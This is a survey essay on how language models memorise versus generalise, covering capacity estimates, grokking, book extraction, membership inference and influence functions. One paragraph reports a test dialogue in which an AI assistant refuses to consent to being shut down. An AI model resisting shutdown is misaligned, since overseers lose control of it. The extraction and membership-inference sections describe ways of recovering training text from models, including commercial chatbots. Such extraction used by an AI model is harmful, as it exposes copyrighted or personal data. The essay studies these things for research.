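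Models can memorise more without generalising less. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) trained models that were identical except for how much extra pressure the training objective put on them to be confident about their training text. More pressure improved accuracy on test questions that the researchers had added to the training data, but hardly changed accuracy on unseen questions. They added only 50 questions per test, which would take up a negligible part of even a small model's capacity, so the result does not conflict with what Morris and colleagues found in models whose capacity was full.

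Models also memorise some passages much more than others. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters past its capacity, and the passages it memorised most tended to be those with the rarest words. Seventeen of the top twenty contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew text, although the dataset was mostly English. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. None of these passages had duplicates, so repetition can't explain why they were memorised. The result fits Feldman's argument about rare cases, since a model trained on almost no Japanese has no general pattern for predicting it.

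### A ceiling for a large model

The capacity figure gives a rough limit for the model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

A 50-token passage would get about a tenth of a bit, while specifying one of two equally likely words takes one bit. The model's capacity must also hold the general patterns it has learned, so even less is available for particular texts. The calculation assumes that a figure measured on models with at most 20 million parameters still holds for one 400 times as large. But even if the true capacity were ten times higher, the average would be only 0.02 bits per token.

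A model with an average this low could still have memorised many passages word for word. If storing a 50-token passage took 100 bits (an invented figure), 28.8 billion bits would be enough for 288 million passages, or about 0.1% of the training text. The model must therefore predict nearly all of its training text in some other way.

The ceiling is less restrictive for simple arithmetic. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries of less than 8 bits each, so it needs under 80,000 bits. A model could easily have memorised them all, including 46 + 37 = 83. For numbers of up to five digits, a full table has 10 billion entries and takes about 176 billion bits, six times the model's capacity. A model that adds these numbers reliably must therefore be using some regularity in the sums.

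But that regularity need not be one shared procedure. Even 3.6 gigabytes would leave ample room for the previous section's 10,000 separate addition procedures. Limited capacity therefore prevents a model from storing its training text, but not from storing redundant copies of any one skill.

### Repetition, dilution and timing

Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models reproduce more of their training text, that longer prompts bring out more of it, and that models are more likely to reproduce passages that occur many times in the data. It is hard to tell why a finished model reproduces a sentence, though, because a sentence that occurs often may also be easy to predict.

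Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by choosing at random how often to repeat each text, so differences in memorisation had to come from the repetition itself. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into the data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times each. The insertions made up less than 0.1% of the tokens.

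The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset could almost always supply a missing personal detail from an invented biography after seeing sixteen copies of it, when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name. The larger model memorised more than the smaller one at every level of repetition. When the researchers kept the number of copies the same but used five times as much other text, the models memorised less on nearly all the tasks. Memorisation therefore depends on how often a text occurs relative to the rest of the data, as well as on how many times the model sees it.

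Timing also had a large effect. When the insertions appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it remembered more than when they were spread throughout. A model's memory of a text can therefore fade if later training doesn't reinforce it, which is another reason to treat capacity as an upper limit.

Hubble also shows that a model can memorise facts independently of their wording. The researchers trained some models on paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. These models could still supply the personal details. When trained on many versions and prompted with only a name, the 8-billion-parameter model did better than the one trained on exact copies. A test for reproduced strings could easily miss such knowledge, which still counts as memorisation in the sense used here.

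Memorising what somebody wrote is different from having a usable model of that person. The inserted chats had random usernames, and each speaker wrote to fit a short persona description. Although the models had memorised the chats, they did little better than chance at choosing the right description out of ten when given a username. When they chose a username to match a description, their best accuracy was 34%, compared with 10% by chance, for chats that appeared 64 times. These models are small by current standards, so larger ones might connect a name with a personality more easily.

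### Books that models know by heart

A model can memorise little of its training books on average and still memorise some of them almost entirely, as Cooper and colleagues showed in 2025. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. At every tenth character of each book, they tested whether 50 tokens of the text would make the model likely to produce the next 50. From Llama 3.1 70B, they could extract about 0.6% of sequences in random samples from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, piece by piece. They could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection, from any model.

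When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the entire book, which they call an extreme case. Extracting a book in pieces does not show that a model can recite it, because the test keeps supplying the real text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also recovered text from four commercial chatbots, ranging from almost a whole book to part of one chapter.

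Longer prompts allowed the researchers to extract more text. With 50 tokens of context, they could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and with 800 tokens nearly 80%. They couldn't extract some other passages in the training data, however long the prompt was. Larger models generally memorised more, but models of similar size could differ widely on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which come from other developers, yielded 4% and 6%. Newer versions of Llama generally memorised more than older ones of similar size.

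The most memorised books tend to be popular ones, perhaps because copies and quotations of them recur across the web, or because people write so much about them. Hubble offers some evidence for the first explanation. When Wei and colleagues inserted equal numbers of passages from popular and unpopular old books into the training text, the smaller model memorised both equally well and the larger one memorised the popular ones only slightly better. So a model can probably continue *Harry Potter* because it has seen the sentences many times, and this ability reveals little about how it would continue something new by J. K. Rowling.

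### Detecting what a model trained on

Most training texts are not famous, and a model may retain something about them that extraction would miss. Morris and colleagues therefore measured how well the loss alone identifies training passages. They used the F1 score, which combines how many of the guesses are right with how many training passages they catch. Here 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They fitted this formula to their results:

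F1 = ½ × (1 + c₁ × σ(c₂ × (D/C + c₃)))

*D* is the size of the dataset, *C* is the model's capacity, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The fitted constants are c₁ = 1.34, c₂ = −0.034 and c₃ = −33.14. (The paper prints the ratio as *C*/*D* instead of *D*/*C*, but the score would then rise as the dataset grew, which contradicts the paper's results.) The score is close to 1 when the dataset is tiny relative to capacity, and falls towards 0.5 as the dataset grows.

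To check the formula, they used it to choose dataset sizes that should give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, then trained two much larger models on datasets of those sizes.

| Parameters | Predicted 0.55 | Predicted 0.75 | Predicted 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 billion | 0.546 | 0.711 | 0.959 |
| 124 million | 0.534 | 0.657 | 0.980 |

The formula is accurate at the low end but is off by 4 and 9 points in the middle, where the curve is steepest. It predicts that the loss gives no usable information about an average passage when a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

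However, a cut-off on the loss is a crude test, because some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled up a stronger method called LiRA. For each model they tested, they trained 128 reference models on random halves of a pool of web text, so that each passage was in the training data of about half of them. They used these models to estimate the loss to expect on a passage with and without training on it, then checked which of the two the tested model's loss resembled more. The difference between those two expected losses is close to a direct measurement of counterfactual memorisation.

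The method beat guessing, but not by much. Hayes and colleagues report the probability that it ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is again guessing. For models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each trained on a single pass through its data at 20 tokens per parameter, this probability ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with size. Repetition helped the method here too, as going through half the data twice raised the figure for a 44-million-parameter model from 0.620 to 0.744. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise concludes that earlier work had overstated LiRA's effectiveness against models trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting.

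Hubble shows most clearly how repetition affects detection, though it uses simpler tests. With the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger dataset, the best test scored only 0.545 on the same scale when a passage from a little-known book had appeared once. The score rose to 0.62 at 4 copies, 0.81 at 16 and almost 1 at 64. This agrees with the low average from the capacity calculation, since a text that appears only once usually leaves little trace.

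Published extraction rates are best read as lower bounds on memorisation, because a model may have kept something about a text even when a test fails to detect it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between success at extraction and success at membership inference, which suggests that the two tests detect different aspects of memorisation. In Hubble, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss on it for the larger model trained on the smaller dataset, but extraction showed no difference until there were 16 copies.

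## When does a model move from memorising to a general procedure?

A small network can fit every example in its training data and, much later in training, switch to a procedure that solves cases it has never seen. For arithmetic tables, the best-supported explanation is that the procedure needs smaller weights than a memorised table but takes longer to form. With plenty of data, networks often learn the procedure without this delay, and with too little they may never learn it. There is much less evidence that large language models go through anything similar in pretraining.

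### The first case of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3. Their best-known case is division modulo 97, which has 9,312 problems. The network had about 400,000 parameters and trained on half of these problems. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

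Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered nearly all of its training problems correctly. On the half of the problems held out of training, it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps and approached perfect accuracy only near 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking. Someone who tested the network at 10,000 steps could have concluded that it could only memorise.

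The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On another table, which combined rearrangements of five objects, a network trained on 25–30% of the entries needed 40–50% more steps to generalise for each 1% cut in the training data. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen problems tended to rise together. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the training limit, even with 95% of the table.

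### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes once it generalises. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. It represents a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2πk/113 and the whole number *k* is called the frequency. It then combines two numbers by the standard identities for the sum of two angles:

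cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. The number 8 becomes 240°, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.866, and 7 becomes 210°, with a cosine of −0.866 and a sine of −0.5. The first identity gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. An angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock, so the answer 3 gets a score of 1. The answers 2 and 4 are close behind, with 0.87 each. Adding the scores from a second frequency, with steps of 150°, gives the answer 3 a total of 2 and every other answer at most 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies in this way.

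To check that the network relied on this method, they removed parts of its output. Removing any of the five frequencies made its predictions significantly worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. This is a shared procedure in the sense used here, because the network uses the same few waves to answer all 12,769 sums. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

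Because Nanda and colleagues knew the procedure, they could also follow it during training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training data without them. For the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, the network memorised. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the trigonometric procedure gradually formed, although the loss on unseen sums stayed flat. That loss then fell suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers. So a network may already contain much of a general procedure while still scoring on tests as if it had only memorised.

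### Why the procedure can replace the table

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the late switch by weight decay, a common addition to the training objective that penalises large weights:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (size of the weights)²

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network answers its training problems correctly, it can still reduce the prediction loss by becoming more confident, but this usually requires larger weights, which increase the penalty. If a general procedure produces equally confident answers with smaller weights than a memorised table, the network can lower the sum of loss and penalty by strengthening the procedure and weakening the table. The table dominates at first only because it forms faster.

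They tested this reasoning in a simple simulation with one memorising part and one general part. When the general part needed larger weights than the memorising part, it never grew. When both parts formed at the same speed, performance on unseen cases improved immediately. The delay appeared only when the general part needed smaller weights than the memorising part and formed more slowly.

The size of the training set matters because each new example adds to what a network must memorise, while a procedure that already covers the example needs no change. There should therefore be a critical amount of data above which the procedure is more efficient than memorising. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had grokked would lose its accuracy on unseen problems if it was trained further on a small enough set, and they then observed this. Near the critical amount of data, a network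 could end up combining memorising with the general procedure, and one such network reached 83% accuracy on unseen problems.

Weight decay thus favours simpler solutions to some extent, which the pretraining loss does not, although a model with small weights does not necessarily have a short description.

However, weight decay can't explain every case. Power and colleagues did not use it in their million-step run. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking in their networks without weight decay or some other pressure against overfitting, but they cite an argument that quirks of the training algorithm can have a similar effect. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They explain grokking by how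 training loss and test loss vary with the size of the weights. A delay therefore doesn't prove that a network has replaced memorised answers with an algorithm. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes the reason for the long delay as still unresolved.

### Two competing timescales

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether a network memorises first whenever it has room for its training data. They used two-layer transformers of many sizes. They trained each network on half of the division table for one of ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, and ran each combination of size and modulus ten times from different random starting points.

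Song and Ye estimated capacity from random answers, as Morris and colleagues did, but found about 0.785 bits per parameter instead of 3.6. Capacity therefore seems to depend on the kind of network and training as well as on the number of parameters. For modulus 113, half the table has 6,328 problems, and memorising their answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, which should fit in a network with about 55,000 parameters. Yet Song and Ye found that networks with considerably more capacity than they needed to memorise the answers still generalised without a delay.

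What mattered was which solution the network reached first. Song and Ye defined the generalisation time as the number of epochs a network takes to get 99% of unseen problems right. The memorisation time is the number it takes to learn 99% of an equally large set of random answers, where there is no rule to find. It followed a simple curve:

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.11 × f)

Here *f* is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Memorising takes about 3,100 epochs when *f* is a half and about 37 when it is a tenth. Larger networks also generalised faster, but size sped up generalisation less than memorisation. As size increased, memorisation therefore became faster than generalisation, and the networks began to grok.

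The size at which the two times were equal predicted almost perfectly how the ten moduli would rank by the size at which grokking began, with a correlation of 0.988. However, grokking typically began at a size 32% smaller than predicted. This gap also changed with the training settings, and the results for deeper networks were inconclusive.

A larger modulus means a larger table, which takes longer to memorise. Song and Ye's fitted curves predict that above a modulus of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), no network size would grok in all ten runs. They found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The exact threshold is uncertain, but the trend is consistent with findings by Power et al. and Nanda et al. that the delay disappears with enough data.

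If this carried over to language models, a model might learn a procedure for common sums without first memorising the examples, and show a delay only for skills that appear rarely in its training text. But Song and Ye studied only modular arithmetic, so this is a guess.

### Looking for grokking in pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for the delay in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They examined ten saved versions from its pretraining, which passed through the data roughly once. For each of four areas (maths, code, common sense and organic chemistry), they tracked the loss on 10,000 training passages and the accuracy on 10,000 test questions.

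Li and colleagues counted a passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. Different groups of passages reached this point at different times, and accuracy on related questions rose later. The delay tended to be longer for passages whose loss settled later. The model also had to memorise many more passages before accuracy jumped in maths and code than in common sense or chemistry. They call this local grokking because there was no single moment when the whole model changed.

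They also looked for changes inside the model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers recorded which experts processed each passage and counted the edits needed to turn one passage's sequence of experts into another's. These sequences were nearly identical early in training, then diverged, and became more alike again after the loss levelled off. Similar passages seemed to share more of their processing, particularly in the early layers, though in the final layer the sequences grew further apart.

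The similarity of routes correlated with accuracy far more strongly than the training loss did, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98 for the number of edits. But the researchers compared at most ten versions of the model, all from the period when accuracy was already rising steadily. Two quantities that change steadily over so few points will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other. Two passages can also use the same experts without sharing a procedure, because an expert may do different things with different inputs.

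Li and colleagues' definition of memorisation is a more serious problem. A passage can have a low loss because it is predictable, and they acknowledge that the loss may level off before the model has reached some of the data, which would count as generalisation under the definition used here. Their evidence shows that a model's test performance can keep improving after its loss on related text has settled, but not that the model first stored the text and then replaced it with a procedure.

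Measuring accuracy also required a little extra training so that the model would follow instructions. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) objects that the delay may therefore not come from pretraining alone. It instead tests saved versions of a model on pairs of sentences that are identical except for a grammatical error in one of them. This isolates the effect of pretraining better, but it tests grammar rather than the kind of multi-step procedure that arithmetic requires.

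### When extra size encourages memorisation

The timescale account implies that a larger network may memorise where a smaller one would find a rule. In an extreme case, reported in *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained four models on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. They also trained models of the same designs on the capitals of 50 places.

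| Parameters (arithmetic) | Unseen problems correct | Capitals correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 attempts | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

When Barron and White trained the models on both tasks together, none solved the unseen problems, and the largest still failed after 1.5 million training steps. However, the 40 attempts were only ten tries at each of four problems. The researchers also reported each model's best score during training and chose the smallest model by increasing its size until it could do the task. When they tested this model on numbers up to 19, it got no additions right and fewer than 5% of subtractions. They concluded that it had not learned a general procedure for arithmetic.

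In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a more complex kind of inference. Their models learned separate facts, such as that A is B's father and B is C's father. The models then had to choose an unstated fact, such as that A is C's grandfather, from ten options without writing out any steps. One set of experiments used about 310,000 facts from a real database, and others used artificial facts that followed known rules.

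Larger models always fitted the training facts better. After long training, however, loss on unseen facts fell as model size increased, then rose again. The excess capacity did harm mainly when training went on too long. A larger model could match the best result if training stopped at the right time, but it didn't need its extra parameters to do so. The smallest sufficient size grew in proportion to a measure of how hard the network of facts was to search, at about 124 parameters per bit, or 0.008 bits per parameter. That is far below the 2 bits of stored knowledge per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li estimated. Wang and colleagues warn that the two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that reasoning takes 250 times as much space as memory.

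*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found a similar pattern in existing language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The larger models generally did better on tests, but their predictions on test text deteriorated faster when training continued too long. More training data may be the remedy. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that small models could learn to combine several facts internally, but the data they needed grew exponentially with the difficulty of the task.

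### Parameters for facts, data for code

The effect of model size looks less discouraging when the training text is more varied. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of documents. They measured skill at answering factual questions separately from skill at writing code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning.

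They compared models trained with the same amount of computation, which is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A larger model therefore has to train on less text. With the smallest amount of computation they tested, for example, a model with 100 million parameters could train on 10 billion tokens, and one with 200 million on 5 billion. Across the nine amounts tested, models did best on factual questions with more parameters than the usual balance between parameters and data, and best on code with more data.

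To test whether this simply reflected how much of each kind of text was in the mixture, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from 11% to over 80% and the share of factual documents from 22% to 85%. Raising the share of either kind shifted the best balance for that kind towards larger models, but factual questions still needed more parameters than code at the same share. They ran this check only at the smallest budget. They suggest that facts are harder to compress, which fits the earlier argument about description length.

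Still, code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning. Writing it also requires remembering function names, and a model may recall solutions to familiar problems from its training text. The finding shows that the two skills benefit differently from size and data, but not how much either depends on a general procedure. It also doesn't support the idea that large models reason worse, since both skills can improve with size when the amount of data grows too.

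### From arithmetic tables to human writing

The experiments on modular arithmetic show that ordinary training can produce one procedure that covers thousands of cases, including cases the network never saw. They are weaker evidence about when this happens in a language model. Nanda and colleagues trained their network for 40,000 epochs on a few thousand sums, whereas a language model may see most passages only once. Their network also solved a single task with a single circuit, and they caution that larger models use more and larger circuits for harder tasks.

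The wording of human text also matters. Wang and colleagues got their clearest results when they replaced the names of people and relations with random numbers. When they wrote the facts as ordinary sentences, the same broad trends appeared but with more noise. Names and phrases contain clues that a model can use to guess an answer without following the chain of facts.

The tables also contain no differences between writers. Every answer in a division table follows the same rule, whereas a collection of sums done by people could include those of a writer who always fails to carry. If that writer had made the mistake in many sums, Varma and colleagues' reasoning suggests that adjusting the shared procedure would be more efficient than storing the writer's answers, but the grokking experiments here didn't use such data. Addition modulo 113, with a single symbol for each number, also doesn't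 involve carrying, so a pretrained model may add ordinary numbers very differently.

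## Which training documents does a model draw on when it reasons?

When a language model solves a simple maths problem, the training documents that most affect its answer often demonstrate the method but rarely contain the answer. For factual questions, the most influential documents contain the answer much more often. This is fairly direct evidence that large models learn procedures from their training text, but it covers only a few kinds of school maths and depends on estimates that researchers have only partly checked. Models also tend to do better with numbers and phrases that are common in their training data, which we would not expect if they used fully general procedures.

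### Estimating the effect of one document

The surest way to measure a document's effect is to train a model with and without it, as in tests of counterfactual memorisation, but nobody can afford to do this for every document. An influence function instead estimates the effect from the finished model. The technique comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula is

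influence of document z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *f* is the log-probability the model gives to a certain answer, and *L* is its loss on the document. Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇f makes the answer more likely, and training on the document moves them along −∇L. If the two directions align, training on the document makes the answer more likely.

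*H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on all the training data curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks a document's push in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the parameters far in those directions would raise the loss on the rest of the data. Suppose a model has two parameters, a document pushes each up by 1, and raising either by 1 adds 1 to the answer's log-probability. If the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, the influence is 1/10 + 1/0.5 = 2.1. Nearly all of it comes from the second parameter, which the other documents constrain less. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the document would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

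For a model with 52 billion parameters, *H* has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes each with a few much smaller matrices. They considered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position in the text separately and contain most of the parameters, and ignored the attention layers, which move information between positions. Even so, calculating gradients for the whole training set would have taken as much computation as pretraining. They therefore scored a sample of at least 10 million passages, using each passage's gradient for many questions at once.

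The formula also assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss, which is not true of large networks. The method instead estimates how the parameters would respond to extra weight on a document if a penalty kept the model close to its present state. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganisations of a network, such as those in grokking. A high score can therefore identify a document that supports a procedure the model uses now, but the model may not have first learned the procedure from that document.

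### More abstract connections in larger models

Grosse and colleagues compared the most influential passages for models of different sizes. One question was about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For a model with 810 million parameters, an influential passage came from a lawsuit over clips meant to secure an elevator. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage solved a trigonometry problem and the next worked out an average number of friends. For a piece of search code with uninformative variable names, an influential passage for the small model repeated the letters A, B and C. One of the top passages for the large model implemented the same algorithm in Java, another programming language.

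Language mattered less in larger models too. The researchers took the English passages that most influenced two English prompts, then translated the prompts into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size. We would expect this if larger models store more of what they know in a form that does not depend on wording.

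However, Grosse and colleagues selected these examples. They skipped passages whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, because those passages often looked irrelevant. It is unclear whether such passages reflect errors in the method or something real about the model. Surprisingly, they also found that a passage had hardly any influence unless phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, so even the large model did not generalise freely from what it had read.

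No single training passage had much influence on the model's output. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt. Influence on maths and programming was concentrated in the middle layers, and influence on memorised quotations and simple facts in the upper layers. This suggests that the model handles the two kinds of task differently, but it does not show what computation the model uses for either.

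The results also bear on author modelling. Grosse and colleagues gave the large model a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. The most influential passage came from a story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, talks to its crew. In role-playing examples like this one, the influential text mostly showed or described characters behaving in a similar way, which the researchers interpret as imitation rather than planning. Predicting a type of character from similar characters is a form of author modelling, though Hal is a fictional character, not an individual writer.

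### Answers for facts, methods for maths

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same technique to compare reasoning with factual recall. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

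The reasoning questions covered three tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time when they wrote out their steps. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line between two points. The factual questions included the height of the tallest mountain and the year the Beinecke Library opened. The researchers chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them right.

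If a model uses one procedure for every slope, a document that helps with one pair of points should help with others. To test this, Ruis and colleagues took each pair of questions and correlated the scores of all 5 million documents. Scores usually correlated when both questions were on the same maths task, most strongly for slopes in the larger model. They mostly did not correlate for pairs of factual questions or questions on different maths tasks. With so many documents, even a correlation of 0.003 would be highly statistically significant, so the contrast between these groups is more informative than the tiny p-values the paper reports.

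The researchers repeated the experiment with control questions that looked like the maths questions but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. They concluded that formatting explained some of the correlation but the procedure explained most of it. The lack of correlation between tasks is consistent with separate procedures for slopes and equations, rather than one ability that covers all mathematical reasoning.

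To compare answers of different lengths, the researchers divided each influence score by the answer's information content, which is higher for answers the model considers less likely. By this measure, individual documents usually had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones, and total influence varied less from one reasoning question to the next. Both differences were larger in the 35-billion-parameter model. Whether a random sample includes the most influential documents therefore depends more on chance for factual questions than for reasoning questions.

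A less expected result was that, in the larger model, the most influential documents accounted for a larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact in many documents to memorise it, but acknowledge that the result could be noise.

They then searched each question's 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%, for the answer, using keywords and a more capable model, and checked the hits by hand. They found the answers to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Even when they found the answer to a reasoning question, the steps came from separate documents.

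The top documents may lack answers to the maths questions because the sample did not contain them. A search of part of the sample found steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and the full answer to one, in documents outside the top 500. For slopes and equations, the search found only three steps, so the lack of answers among the top documents is weak evidence against memorisation on those tasks. The evidence is stronger for arithmetic but not conclusive, because a product such as 3 × 7 = 21 probably appears in so many documents that no single one would have much influence, even if the model had memorised the product.

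The documents that did rank highly are more persuasive evidence. Explanations of how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in *y* by the difference in *x*, and another was a multiple-choice question about the formula. Both can be useful without containing the numbers in the question.

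Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that covers programming, appeared at the top of the reasoning rankings about ten times as often as chance would predict, and other code about twice as often. But code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so the study shows that code matters to reasoning, but not that adding more code of any kind would improve it. For factual questions, the top sources included Wikipedia and trivia.

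### The documents outside the sample

Ruis and colleagues raise the most important objection to their own conclusion. They scored only a sample of the training data, which may have missed rare but decisive documents that the models relied on. If it did, the documents they studied would all be relatively unimportant, and the right conclusion would be that models reason by drawing on sparse and unusual sources, almost the opposite of what they concluded.

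They consider this unlikely for three reasons. The influential documents they found were clearly relevant to the questions, while documents containing answers to the steps were in the sample but not influential. Scores also correlated strongly within a task, and that correlation mostly disappeared with the control questions. They also argue that a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. These are good reasons to think that the documents in the sample support a common procedure, but they don't rule out a more influential document elsewhere. The researchers describe their work as evidence rather than proof.

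The study has other limits. It covers three narrow maths tasks, and questions within a task differ mainly in their numbers, so it can't show whether a model uses the same procedure for different writers. Like Grosse and colleagues, the researchers treated the attention layers as fixed, although earlier work had found that some forms of reasoning take place there. They also traced answers from fine-tuned models only to pretraining documents, so they missed anything the models had learned from the fine-tuning data.

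### Checking the method by training again

An influence score is useful only if the highly ranked documents taught the model what the researcher thinks they did. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by training pairs of models. One model was trained on a full collection of text, and the other on the same collection without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or related to particular facts. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, those sentences had probably taught it. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

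For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences showed the relevant pattern. For reflexives, such as "The boy hurt himself", only 30% did, whereas a simple keyword search found relevant sentences every time. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still related. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

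Facts were harder to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned only one. So a document that contains an answer may influence the model without ranking near the top. This weakens the inference Ruis and colleagues draw from missing answers, though it doesn't explain why answers were so much rarer for reasoning than for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on at most 5.6 billion tokens and warn that the pattern may differ at larger scales.

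A score may also reflect the form of a text rather than its content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) took questions from five tests and wrote the answers in seven formats, including true or false, lettered options and structured data. They compared the gradients these examples produced in eight models. After a correction for noise, the gradients of examples from different tests with the same kind of answer format had a similarity of about 0.4, where 1 means identical directions. The similarity was about zero for examples from the same test with different kinds of format.

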